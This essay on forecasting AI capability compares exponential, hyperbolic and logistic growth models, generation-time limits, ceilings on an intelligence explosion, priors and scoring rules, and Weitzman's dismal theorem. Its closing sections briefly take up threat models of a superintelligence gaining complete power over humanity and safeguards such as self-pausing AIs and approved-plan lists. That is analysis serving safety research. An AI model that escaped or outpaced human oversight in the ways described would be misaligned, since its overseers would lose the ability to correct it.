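Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy needed to repair the climate, but it helps little in predicting how capable AI will be in 2030 or 2035. For that, forecasters use growth models, which are equations that relate how fast a quantity is rising to how large it already is. Some of these models have a ceiling and others grow without limit, but the two kinds can look almost the same over the range covered by data.

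### Three growth equations

Let $A$ be a measure of AI capability and $k$ a positive constant. The simplest model makes the rate of increase proportional to the level already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA$$

The solution is exponential growth, $A(t) = A_0 e^{kt}$, where $A_0$ is the starting level. Capability doubles at regular intervals and has no ceiling, but it is finite at every date.

Growth is faster if better AI also speeds up the research that improves AI. One common assumption is that the rate of increase is proportional to $A^2$:

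$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^2, \qquad A(t) = \frac{A_0}{1 - t/t^*}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{kA_0}$$

If a system twice as capable improves four times as fast, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes five years, the second takes two and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite time $t^*$, here ten years, called a finite-time singularity.

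The logistic model adds a ceiling $K$ to exponential growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

Far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At one hundredth of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 1 per cent lower than it would be with no ceiling. At half the ceiling, it is 50 per cent lower, and near the top it approaches zero, which gives the curve its S shape.

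The next table starts capability at 1 and lets it double every year, apart from the effect of the ceiling.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000,000 | Ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.00 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 91 |

After one year, a forecaster would have to measure capability to within 1 per cent to notice the ceiling at 100, and no measure of AI is that precise. After three years the shortfall is nearly 7 per cent, but an exponential that doubles every 12.4 months passes through the same point, so the forecaster could easily attribute it to slightly slower growth. Even after ten years, the forecaster couldn't detect the ceiling at a million. A long exponential trend is therefore decent evidence that the ceiling isn't close to current capability, but almost no evidence of how far above it the ceiling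 is.

### The date and the level

Hyperbolic growth makes the height of the ceiling matter in a peculiar way. Suppose capability follows the hyperbola until it hits a ceiling at $M$ times the starting level, and then stops dead. Setting $A = MA_0$ in the solution gives the time at which this happens:

$$\frac{t}{t^*} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}$$

Growth reaches a ceiling 100 times the starting level after 99 per cent of the time to the singularity, and a ceiling a million times the starting level after 99.9999 per cent. The table compares this with exponential growth whose first doubling takes the same time.

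| Level reached | Hyperbolic growth, singularity after 10 years | Exponential growth, doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 5 years | 5 years |
| 10 times | 9 years | 16.6 years |
| 100 times | 9.9 years | 33 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 9.99999 years | 100 years |
| Infinite | 10 years | Never |

In the hyperbolic model, the last ten-thousandfold increase takes about 36 days. The ceiling therefore has little effect on when growth ends, but it largely determines what the machines will be able to do by then. In the exponential model, the ceiling affects both, because reaching the higher ceiling takes three times as long as reaching the lower one.

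Real growth would probably slow gradually as capability neared the ceiling. Multiplying $kA^2$ by the logistic factor, $1 - A/K$, models this slowdown. Capability then reaches half of the lower ceiling after about 10.3 years and half of the higher one after 10.0001 years, so the conclusion still holds.

Published models also put most of their growth near the end. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Nearly all of that growth comes in the last few days, when the equation is least likely to hold.

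An unknown ceiling is thus a poor reason to reject a date from a hyperbolic model, and doubts about the other inputs are a better one. If $k$ is 10 per cent higher than the forecaster thought, the ten-year singularity arrives eleven months early, which is much more than the 36 days between the two ceilings. But the singularity is not evidence that machines will be a million times better than today's, because a ceiling at 100 would produce almost the same curve until the final weeks.

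### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot forecast in *Science* that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over about two thousand years. Their formula put the population in year $t$ at 179 billion divided by $(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}$.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
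|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | Infinite on 13 November | 8.3 |

The formula predicted population rather well for 35 years. In 1975 there were even more people than it predicted, and anyone checking only the totals could have kept trusting it until the 1990s. The growth rate showed the problem much earlier. In hyperbolic growth the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and by 1995 it should have been 3.1 per cent a year. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5 per cent by 1995.

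Population growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, not because food or space ran out, and the formula did not account for that choice. AI progress could likewise slow for a reason that no current model includes. The failed forecast shows that a formula can fit two thousand years of data well and still be useless for predicting the next sixty-six, though it doesn't show that every hyperbolic forecast will fail.

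### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Many models of self-improving AI use the equation $dA/dt = kA^r$. When $r$ is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this link between faster-than-exponential growth and a singularity comes from the choice of equation.

For a more general rule, $dA/dt = f(A)$, the time needed to climb from $A_0$ to infinity is

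$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

A singularity requires this integral to be finite, which it is for $f(A) = A^2$ but not for $f(A) = A \ln A$. In the second case, successive doublings of $A$ take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of these times eventually exceeds any number of years. $A$ then grows double exponentially, meaning that its number of digits grows exponentially.

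Ord thinks such an equation could arise naturally. If there are $A$ AI researchers and each one's output is proportional to $\ln A$, because they learn from their colleagues, then total progress is proportional to $A \ln A$. He admits that this requires narrow conditions, because a small loss from duplicated work or from ideas getting harder to find would produce a different equation.

His stronger argument concerns the generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. Equations like $dA/dt = kA^2$ treat the feedback as continuous, as if every tiny improvement instantly helped to make the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before it can help build its successor. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't reach infinity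 by then.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound as the rounds continue. Extra growth per round can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In one of his examples, the $n$th round takes $1/n$ units of time and multiplies capability by $2^A$, which is extremely fast growth, but no singularity occurs. A singularity does occur in another example, where the $n$th round takes $1/n^{1.01}$ units of time and adds only $1/n$ to capability.

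The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple model of the effect in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after two years of research, and the researchers are AI systems running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the singularity comes after four years. Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because the chips take that long to build. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles four times a year, so growth is exponential and never reaches a singularity.

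| Ceiling | Time to reach it with no minimum | Time to reach it with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 7 doublings, or 128 times the start | 3.97 years | 4.5 years |
| 20 doublings, or about a million times | 3.999996 years | 7.75 years |

A minimum generation time makes the date when growth ends depend on the ceiling again, so a forecaster who expects generation times to level off can't ignore the ceiling, even to predict only that date.

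Ord thinks it very likely that generation times have a minimum. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades to develop, while a better way of training a model takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But a fixed model that keeps rewriting its scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which forecasters now have to guess.

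### Where an intelligence explosion might stop

A minimum generation time limits how fast capability rises. To limit how high it rises takes a ceiling, and Ord distinguishes six:

- the limits of intelligence itself, which would constrain even a perfect reasoner
- the most intelligence that a given amount of matter and energy can support
- the limits of a type of hardware, such as silicon chips
- the limits of a type of algorithm, such as neural networks
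- gaps in the training data, especially for skills and local knowledge that people can't easily put into words
- defects in the AI that starts the process, which could make it stall before any of the others.

An intelligence explosion stops at the lowest of these limits that its machines cannot raise. A new kind of chip would raise the third limit, and robots that gather their own experience might raise the fifth, but nothing would raise the first. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels. If one levelled off, that would not prove that intelligence could go no further, because the machines might only have lacked an alternative to silicon chips.

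Ord describes a plausible course for an intelligence explosion with limits on both its speed and its height. At first, people do all the research and growth is exponential at roughly today's pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shorten and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability nears some ceiling and growth levels off, completing an S-curve. The super-exponential equations describe only the second stage, although forecasters often use them for the later stages too.

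In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) assumes that AI capability has a finite frontier. His central quantity, which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, is the ratio of how much an improvement helps later research to how quickly that research gets harder. When the ratio is above 1, improvements lead to larger ones, and when it is below 1, their effects die away. Difficulty rises without limit as capability approaches the frontier, so the ratio must fall below 1 before capability reaches it.

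Burtsev's reference scenarios show how much the forecast depends on where the frontier is. They put the frontier at 1, human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and set the difficulty at $2/(1-x)$ for capability $x$. If the help from each improvement stays at 5, the reproduction number is 1.25 at human level and 0.5 at superintelligence. Self-amplification would end at 0.6, so progress would have to cover most of the distance from human level to superintelligence without it. These positions are illustrative. Burtsev warns that the frontier belongs to one research paradigm and that a scientific advance could move it, so the model is not evidence for a final ceiling.

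### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence. But he doubts that growth could stay exponential or hyperbolic while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, as many accounts of an intelligence explosion require. He argues that such growth is so unusual that its defenders need strong evidence that it will happen, not just that physics allows it.

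*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), the working paper that preceded the published article, sets out four further objections. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Any single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Energy, money and the size of atoms limit hardware. Enormous increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance.

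There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad reports that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He also cites an economic study of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. According to the study, the productivity of research on chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more on that research.

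Growth can continue as ideas get harder to find if the number of researchers grows fast enough. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity over about 21 doublings of chip capacity means that each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the last. If each doubling also doubled the AI workforce doing the research, the next would take about 57 per cent as long ($1.15/2$), so growth would accelerate even though ideas kept getting harder to find. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, with the workforce still doubling, it would take one and a half times as long and growth would slow.

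Thorstad's example therefore supports his opponents' case more than his own on research labour. But making chips also requires factories, and a larger AI workforce doesn't necessarily build those faster. His points about bottlenecks and physical constraints are stronger here than his point about ideas.

The argument from computing power has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the scale used to measure gains. Thorstad cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields. But a linear gain in chess or Go ratings is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad can fairly reply that his opponents must then say which scale they mean. He notes that transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years and that hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

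*Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) answers the sceptics partly by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and arguing that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Ord gives a reason to take modest speed-ups seriously. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Even without a singularity, society would have a tenth of the time to adapt.

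One reader of the paper questioned its assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research, because copies of an AI are identical while each new human brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that if a company could copy a talented engineer, Ava, at will, the copies could still learn and have new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less talented ones. The reader accepted this for a couple of copies, but answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. This objection gets stronger as the number of copies grows, because the alternative to a million Avas is a scientific community whose members disagree with each other.

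*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between the two camps, concluding in its abstract that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that rapid, safety-relevant self-improvement is credible. The camps disagree less than they appear to. Even in his more strongly worded working paper, Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a great obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A machine could meet the usual definitions of superintelligence without being a thousand times more intelligent than a person on any scale, and his case is much weaker against a forecast of such a machine.

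### Research tasks that machines can't yet do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts a number on Thorstad's worry about bottlenecks. The model divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. However much computing power the laboratory has, its research output can't exceed

$$R_{\max} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

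Here $L$ is what the human researchers would produce with no automation, and $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The formula applies when $\sigma$ is below 1, which means the tasks are complements.

With 90 per cent of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, output is capped at $1/0.1^2$, or 100 times the human-only level. This is the product of two tenfold gains. First, people no longer have to do the automated tasks, so ten times as many can work on each remaining one. Second, total output at this elasticity is the harmonic mean of the outputs of all the tasks, so it rises tenfold when output on nine tenths of them becomes unlimited. In the same way, a driver's average speed would rise tenfold if they could cover nine tenths of the distance instantly.

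| Share of tasks automated | Cap with elasticity 0 | Cap with elasticity 0.5 | Cap with elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human-only output | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

At an elasticity of 0, the caps are the same as under Amdahl's law, with the share of tasks automated in place of the share of time spent thinking. Tadepalli uses a baseline elasticity of 0.61, but the plausible range is 0 to 0.83, so the cap at any given level of automation is very uncertain.

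The cap limits how much research is done at any one time, not how high intelligence can go. Capability can keep rising as long as useful research continues, and the cap rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates from the task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. At an elasticity of 0.5, one doubling would then raise the automated share from 90 to 96 per cent and the cap from 100 to about 600.

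With a fixed amount of hardware and a fixed number of people, progress keeps accelerating only if AI improves fast enough in two ways. It must learn new tasks, or people become the bottleneck. It must also use less computing power on tasks it can already do, or the laboratory will have too few automated researchers. Tadepalli expresses each as a rate of return that has to exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that vary the inputs across their plausible ranges.

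Tadepalli says this isn't a 49 per cent probability of an explosion. The main uncertainty is how fast AI is getting cheaper to run, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and doesn't cover fully automated research.

The model assumes that efficiency can improve forever, so nothing in it could stop an explosion once it had begun. It also assumes that feedback is continuous, so any lasting acceleration ends in a singularity. Ord's work on generation time gives good reason to doubt that inference. The simulations are better evidence about whether progress could accelerate than about how far it would go.

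### Ceilings in published forecasts

In the standard models of research that economists have applied to AI, ideas get steadily harder to find but never run out, so a forecaster who wants a ceiling has to add one. Ord points out that the lack of a limit follows from the models' simple equations, and that slightly more flexible equations can easily level off.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden set a ceiling on software efficiency in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They suppose that, starting from the first AI that can fully automate AI research, software could become between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reached its limits. The top of that range is ten billion times the bottom. If growth were hyperbolic, the choice of limit would hardly affect when growth ended, but if it were exponential,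 the higher limit would take about 2.7 times as long to reach. Efficiency here measures how much computing a given performance takes, so even the higher limit doesn't mean a mind $10^{16}$ times more intelligent.

The AI Futures Model, by some of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will pass a series of milestones. At the last one, the gap between AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and a typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasting a date for that milestone assumes only that the ceiling is above it. The date would be the same whether AI stopped improving just past the milestone or kept improving for centuries, as long as the approaching ceiling hadn't already slowed progress.

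Surveys of researchers have mostly covered the speed of progress. Thorstad's working paper cites a 2016 survey in which the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, slightly more than half of respondents gave at least roughly even odds that a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Neither result shows how far respondents thought progress could go.

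The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because data or energy run short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Presenting several curves is more honest than fitting one and reporting its error bars, because much of the uncertainty is about which curve to use.

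Genewein and colleagues estimate roughly how much the choice of growth model matters. They multiply recent annual gains in hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times) and round the result down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective computing power. Ten more years at that rate would multiply computing power by ten billion. If capability rises in proportion to computing power, it would grow by the same factor. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, each tenfold increase in computing power would add the same amount, so capability would rise by ten equal steps over the decade. They think it is impossible to say definitely which of these will happen, or whether the result will fall somewhere in between.

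Progress on the broadest measure of AI capability has not slowed so far. That measure is the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its later pages on new models give the best score as 125.8 in March 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The best score rose by about 9 points a year over the first interval and about 16 over the last. Most of the speed-up came in 2024, and Epoch's more recent analysis finds a steady trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

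Even a clear acceleration would be hard to interpret. Ord imagines a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is finite at every date, although it looks like a hyperbola at the start. Burtsev adds that higher spending can produce rapid progress without any self-amplification, while a process that has just begun to amplify itself may look ordinary. The yearly gain in Epoch's index would be a better sign of a ceiling than the score, but even the gain could hold steady until capability was a large fraction of the way to the ceiling.

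## How a forecast should carry an unknown ceiling

Forecasters can learn little from past progress about how high the ceiling on machine intelligence is, so they have to choose how to allow for it. An unbounded forecast makes no allowance for a ceiling.

### Walsh's limits and Yampolskiy's reply

Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives six reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will run away exponentially, one of which is that intelligence may have limits. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to those limits, but little reason to think that the limits must be far above us. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, so he wasn't arguing for a ceiling at our level.

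Walsh suggests that some limits may emerge from complexity rather than directly from the laws of physics. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships per person, estimated from the brain and group sizes of primates. But this is a limit on human brains, so it doesn't show where a machine's limit would be.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replies that limits definitely exist but may be too distant for machines to reach in practice. In that case, an intelligence explosion would look the same to us as if there were no limits. He calls this an open question.

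They also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that a system could keep improving itself forever without exceeding double its original intelligence, if each gain were half as large as the last. Yampolskiy answers that some shrinking gains add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Both are right about the mathematics, but Yampolskiy's series grows extremely slowly. A system that followed it, starting at 1, would reach only about 14 after a million improvements and would need more than $10^{43}$ of them to reach 100. Although this system has no ceiling, one with a ceiling of 50 could easily achieve more in practice.

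Neither of them gives a reason to conclude that there is no ceiling just because the ceiling is unknown. Yampolskiy's reply shows that the ceiling might not matter, so a forecaster should give that possibility some probability, but an unbounded forecast treats it as certain.

### Why indifference doesn't settle it

A forecaster who wants to be neutral about an unknown ceiling has to choose among several ways of treating every possible height alike. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the ceiling on some ability is between 1 and 1,000 times the level of the best humans. The forecaster could give every level the same probability, so that a ceiling between 500 and 501 is as likely as one between 5 and 6. The forecaster could also give every doubling the same probability, as in the earlier estimate of a maximum from a few species.

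A third way is to express the ceiling as a time. If a machine ten times as capable does the same work in a tenth of the time, a ceiling on capability sets a minimum time for the work. For a job that takes the best human 1,000 hours, the minimum is between 1 and 1,000 hours, and the forecaster could give every hour in that range the same probability.

| Chance that the ceiling is above | Every level equally likely | Every doubling equally likely | Every minimum time equally likely |
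|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the best humans | 99.9% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 times | 99% | 67% | 10% |
| 100 times | 90% | 33% | 1% |

The same ignorance gives a 99, 67 or 10 per cent chance that the ceiling is more than ten times above us.

Statisticians often require a neutral prior not to depend on the units of measurement. The economist Martin Weitzman explains in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that any prior meeting this condition must give a value $M$ a probability density proportional to $1/M^k$, for some number $k$. All three priors in the table have this form within their range, with $k$ equal to 0, 1 and 2, so the condition doesn't help to choose between them. The prior with $k = 1$ is a reasonable default, but choosing it is still a judgment.

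The forecaster also has to choose where the range ends. If the ceiling could be up to a million times human level, the 67 per cent in the middle column rises to 83 per cent. As the range grows without limit, the chance that the ceiling exceeds any given level approaches 100 per cent in the first two columns. This is probably the closest anyone can get to proving that an unknown ceiling amounts to having no ceiling. But the conclusion comes from the forecaster's choice of an infinite range, and even then it fails in the last column, where the chance of a ceiling more than ten times human level stays at 10 per cent.

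Neutrality doesn't give an answer, so forecasters need reasons for their probabilities, and the date of the forecast provides one. In a conversation transcribed as *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that for any fixed amount of computing there is some smartest system. A forecast for 2035 is about the computers that will exist then, so it has a ceiling even if intelligence in general has none. Forecasters can estimate how much computing there will be, but not what the best possible program would do with it.

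The likely ceiling also depends on the task. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two kinds of task on which AI could do little better than humans. Some, like tic-tac-toe, are so easy that we already do them almost perfectly. Others, like predicting the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead, are so hard that no one can do them well. A forecaster should therefore consider a ceiling near human level much more likely for long-range prediction than for proving theorems.

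### A forecast with three possible ceilings

A forecaster can account for an unknown ceiling by making a separate forecast for each possible height and averaging the forecasts. As an illustration, they might give the ceiling a 15 per cent chance of being near the best humans, 35 per cent of being moderately above them, and 50 per cent of being far above them.

The forecaster considers two feats. One requires slightly superhuman ability by a certain date, and the other requires far more ability by a later date. For each feat, there is a 60 per cent chance that ability would grow to the required level in time if no ceiling stopped it.

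| Ceiling | Probability | Chance of the easier feat | Chance of the harder feat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the best humans | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderately above them | 35% | 60% | 0% |
| Far above them | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Forecast with the three ceilings | | 51% | 30% |
| Unbounded forecast | | 60% | 60% |

The easier feat is possible under the two higher ceilings, so its probability is $(0.35 + 0.50) \times 0.60 = 0.51$. The harder one is possible only under the highest ceiling, so its probability is $0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.30$. Leaving out the ceiling raises both forecasts to 0.60, which adds 9 percentage points to the first and doubles the second.

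The two forecasts depend on different beliefs about the ceiling. If the forecaster doubles the probability of a near ceiling to 30 per cent and lowers that of a moderate ceiling by the same amount, the probability of the easier feat falls to 42 per cent, while that of the harder feat stays at 30. Forecasting whether machines will slightly outperform the best radiologists therefore requires an opinion only about ceilings near human ability, for which brains, games and recent AI systems provide some evidence. To predict a machine that can redesign the human body, a forecaster needs an opinion about ceilings far above human ability, for which there is hardly any evidence.

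The example makes two simplifications. It assumes that progress doesn't slow down until it reaches the ceiling, but progress would probably slow earlier, which would lower both forecasts further. It also assumes that the 60 per cent figure doesn't already account for a ceiling. If the figure came from a survey of experts who had already thought about limits, reducing it would count the same doubt twice.

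The forecaster can also learn from what happens. If a machine performs the easier feat, that rules out the near ceiling. The moderate ceiling then has a 41 per cent chance and the far one 59 per cent, and the forecast for the harder feat rises from 30 to 35 per cent, not counting anything the success shows about the speed of growth. If instead no machine has performed the harder feat by its forecast date, the probability of a far ceiling falls from 50 to 29 per cent.

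A forecaster who assumes there is no ceiling can't learn about one in this way. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so the forecaster can only conclude from each missed date that growth is slower than expected.

### What a scoring rule does to certainty

Forecasting tournaments grade forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the probabilities with what happened. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If growth is likely to reach any given level eventually, the probability in an unbounded forecast rises towards 100 per cent as the date gets later. The forecast with three ceilings never goes above 50 per cent for the harder feat. The table gives the penalties if that feat has not happened by the date.

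| Chance that growth would reach the level by the date | Penalty for the unbounded forecast | Penalty for the forecast with three ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.68 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |

If the feat does happen, the unbounded forecaster's penalty is always 0.69 lower, because the probability it gave is exactly twice the other forecaster's. So ruling out a ceiling can improve a forecaster's score on this question by only 0.69, but can worsen it without limit.

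An infinite penalty may seem excessive, and other scoring rules avoid it. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the feat happens, while a forecast of 100 per cent gets 0 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't. If the chance really is even, the forecast of 100 per cent has an average penalty of 0.5, twice that of the forecast of 50 per cent.

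### Extreme cases and the dismal theorem

A small probability of an extremely high ceiling can account for most of the average ceiling. If the ceiling is between 1 and 1,000 times human level, and is equally likely to fall in any doubling within that range, the median is about 32 and the average is about 145. If the range goes up to a million, the median is 1,000 but the average is about 72,000. Nine tenths of that average comes from ceilings above 100,000, which have a one in six chance. The expected ceiling therefore depends mostly on the top of the range the forecaster chose.

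Economists have debated this kind of problem in relation to climate change. Weitzman's 2009 article proves what he calls a "dismal theorem". Scientists have only limited data from which to estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Averaging over all the possible strengths makes the tail of the distribution "fat", so the probability of a disaster falls fairly slowly as its size increases. Each further loss also hurts more as people get poorer. In Weitzman's model, the harm grows faster than the probability falls, so the value of having a little more to live on in the future becomes infinite.

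The expected loss can be unlimited even when the worst disasters are almost impossible. For example, if each level of disaster is half as likely as the one before but three times as bad, it adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss. If there is no highest level, the total grows without limit.

Weitzman removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, linked to how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. But the answer then depends heavily on that amount. In one of his examples, life on Earth is worth 1,000 times current consumption per person, and avoiding a 0.5 per cent chance of losing it is worth giving up 83 per cent of consumption. If life on Earth is worth only 100 times, his rough figure for a single human life, his formula gives 33 per cent.

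The economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman had made an important point but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explains his objections in more detail. The theorem holds only if zero consumption is infinitely bad, and a society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were one in $10^{1,000,000}$.

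Nordhaus adds that the result no longer holds if the climate's response has a finite upper limit, and he thinks ice-core records support a limit of around 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He also examined falls in economic output in 188 countries since 1950 and found that the tail of their distribution was too thin to trigger the theorem under normal assumptions about risk. This last point is weaker because Weitzman was worried about a disaster without precedent in that record.

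Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that a limit on temperature would not usefully limit the harm, which could still be as large as the value of civilisation or of all life on Earth. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about its particular mathematics. Nordhaus has the better argument about infinity, but Weitzman's practical problem remains once the infinity is removed, because the answer still depends on a bound nobody knows how to set.

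Weitzman and Nordhaus both mention AI briefly. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes, though he considered climate change more worrying, and Nordhaus refers to "robotic enslavement". Neither analysed machine intelligence, and only part of their debate applies to it.

Weitzman's warning against treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero does apply to both near and very high ceilings. A forecaster who can't say whether the chance of a near ceiling is 5 or 20 per cent shouldn't treat it as zero, and neither should a sceptic who can't estimate the chance of a very high one. Expected capability is also sensitive to an arbitrary bound, as in Weitzman's analysis, which is a good reason to forecast the probability of particular feats instead.

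Harm mostly would not keep growing with capability. Once a machine can kill everyone, making it a million times more capable would not make that outcome any worse. To estimate the risk of extinction, a forecaster needs to know how likely the ceiling is to be above that level, but not how far above. Benefits could keep growing for longer, so the possibility of a very high ceiling affects a forecast of benefits more.

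Nordhaus's most useful point may be that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect what we do about asteroids, however much they add to the expected loss. Similarly, if no safeguard would work against an all-powerful machine, the possibility of such a machine gives no reason to prefer one safeguard to another.

### No ceiling as a design assumption

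An insurance company that pays pensions for life loses money if its customers live longer than expected, so it plans for long lives. When the same company sells life insurance, it plans for early deaths. These plans don't contradict each other because each uses a design assumption, a worst case that the company adopts to keep the plan safe without claiming that it is likely.

The best reason to assume that superintelligence has no ceiling is to test whether an AI's design is safe. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do something terrible, he says, the design has a bug, even if nobody expects the AI to become that powerful. He compares this to NASA finding that a rocket's code would make its engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA would fix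 the code even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years.

The test changes what designers build. Yudkowsky would have the AI detect any new capability that nobody has checked, and pause itself until the programmers approve. Relying on people to notice unexpected gains in power and press a pause button works only if power never grows faster than they can react. He also recommends limiting an AI to kinds of plan that its users have approved, instead of forbidding the bad ones they can think of. A narrow list of permitted plans will still exclude whatever a more capable AI invents, which a list of forbidden plans will miss.

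This makes sense when underestimating a machine does much more harm than overestimating it. If a precaution costs £1 million and prevents a loss of £100 million, it is worth having whenever the chance of needing it is above 1 per cent. Designers who put the chance of a machine being that capable at only 5 per cent should still take the precaution, but their forecast should stay at 5 per cent.

### What goes wrong when the assumption becomes a forecast

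It is hard to plan for a scenario every day without coming to expect it. Wulfsohn (2018) describes this happening to him in *The tyranny of the god scenario*. The idea that a superintelligence would arrive suddenly and have complete power over humanity dominated his thinking, even though he would have put the probability at much less than 50 per cent if asked. Other possibilities felt "much less real", and he paid little attention to slower progress or to a world in which several powerful countries had advanced AI under human control.

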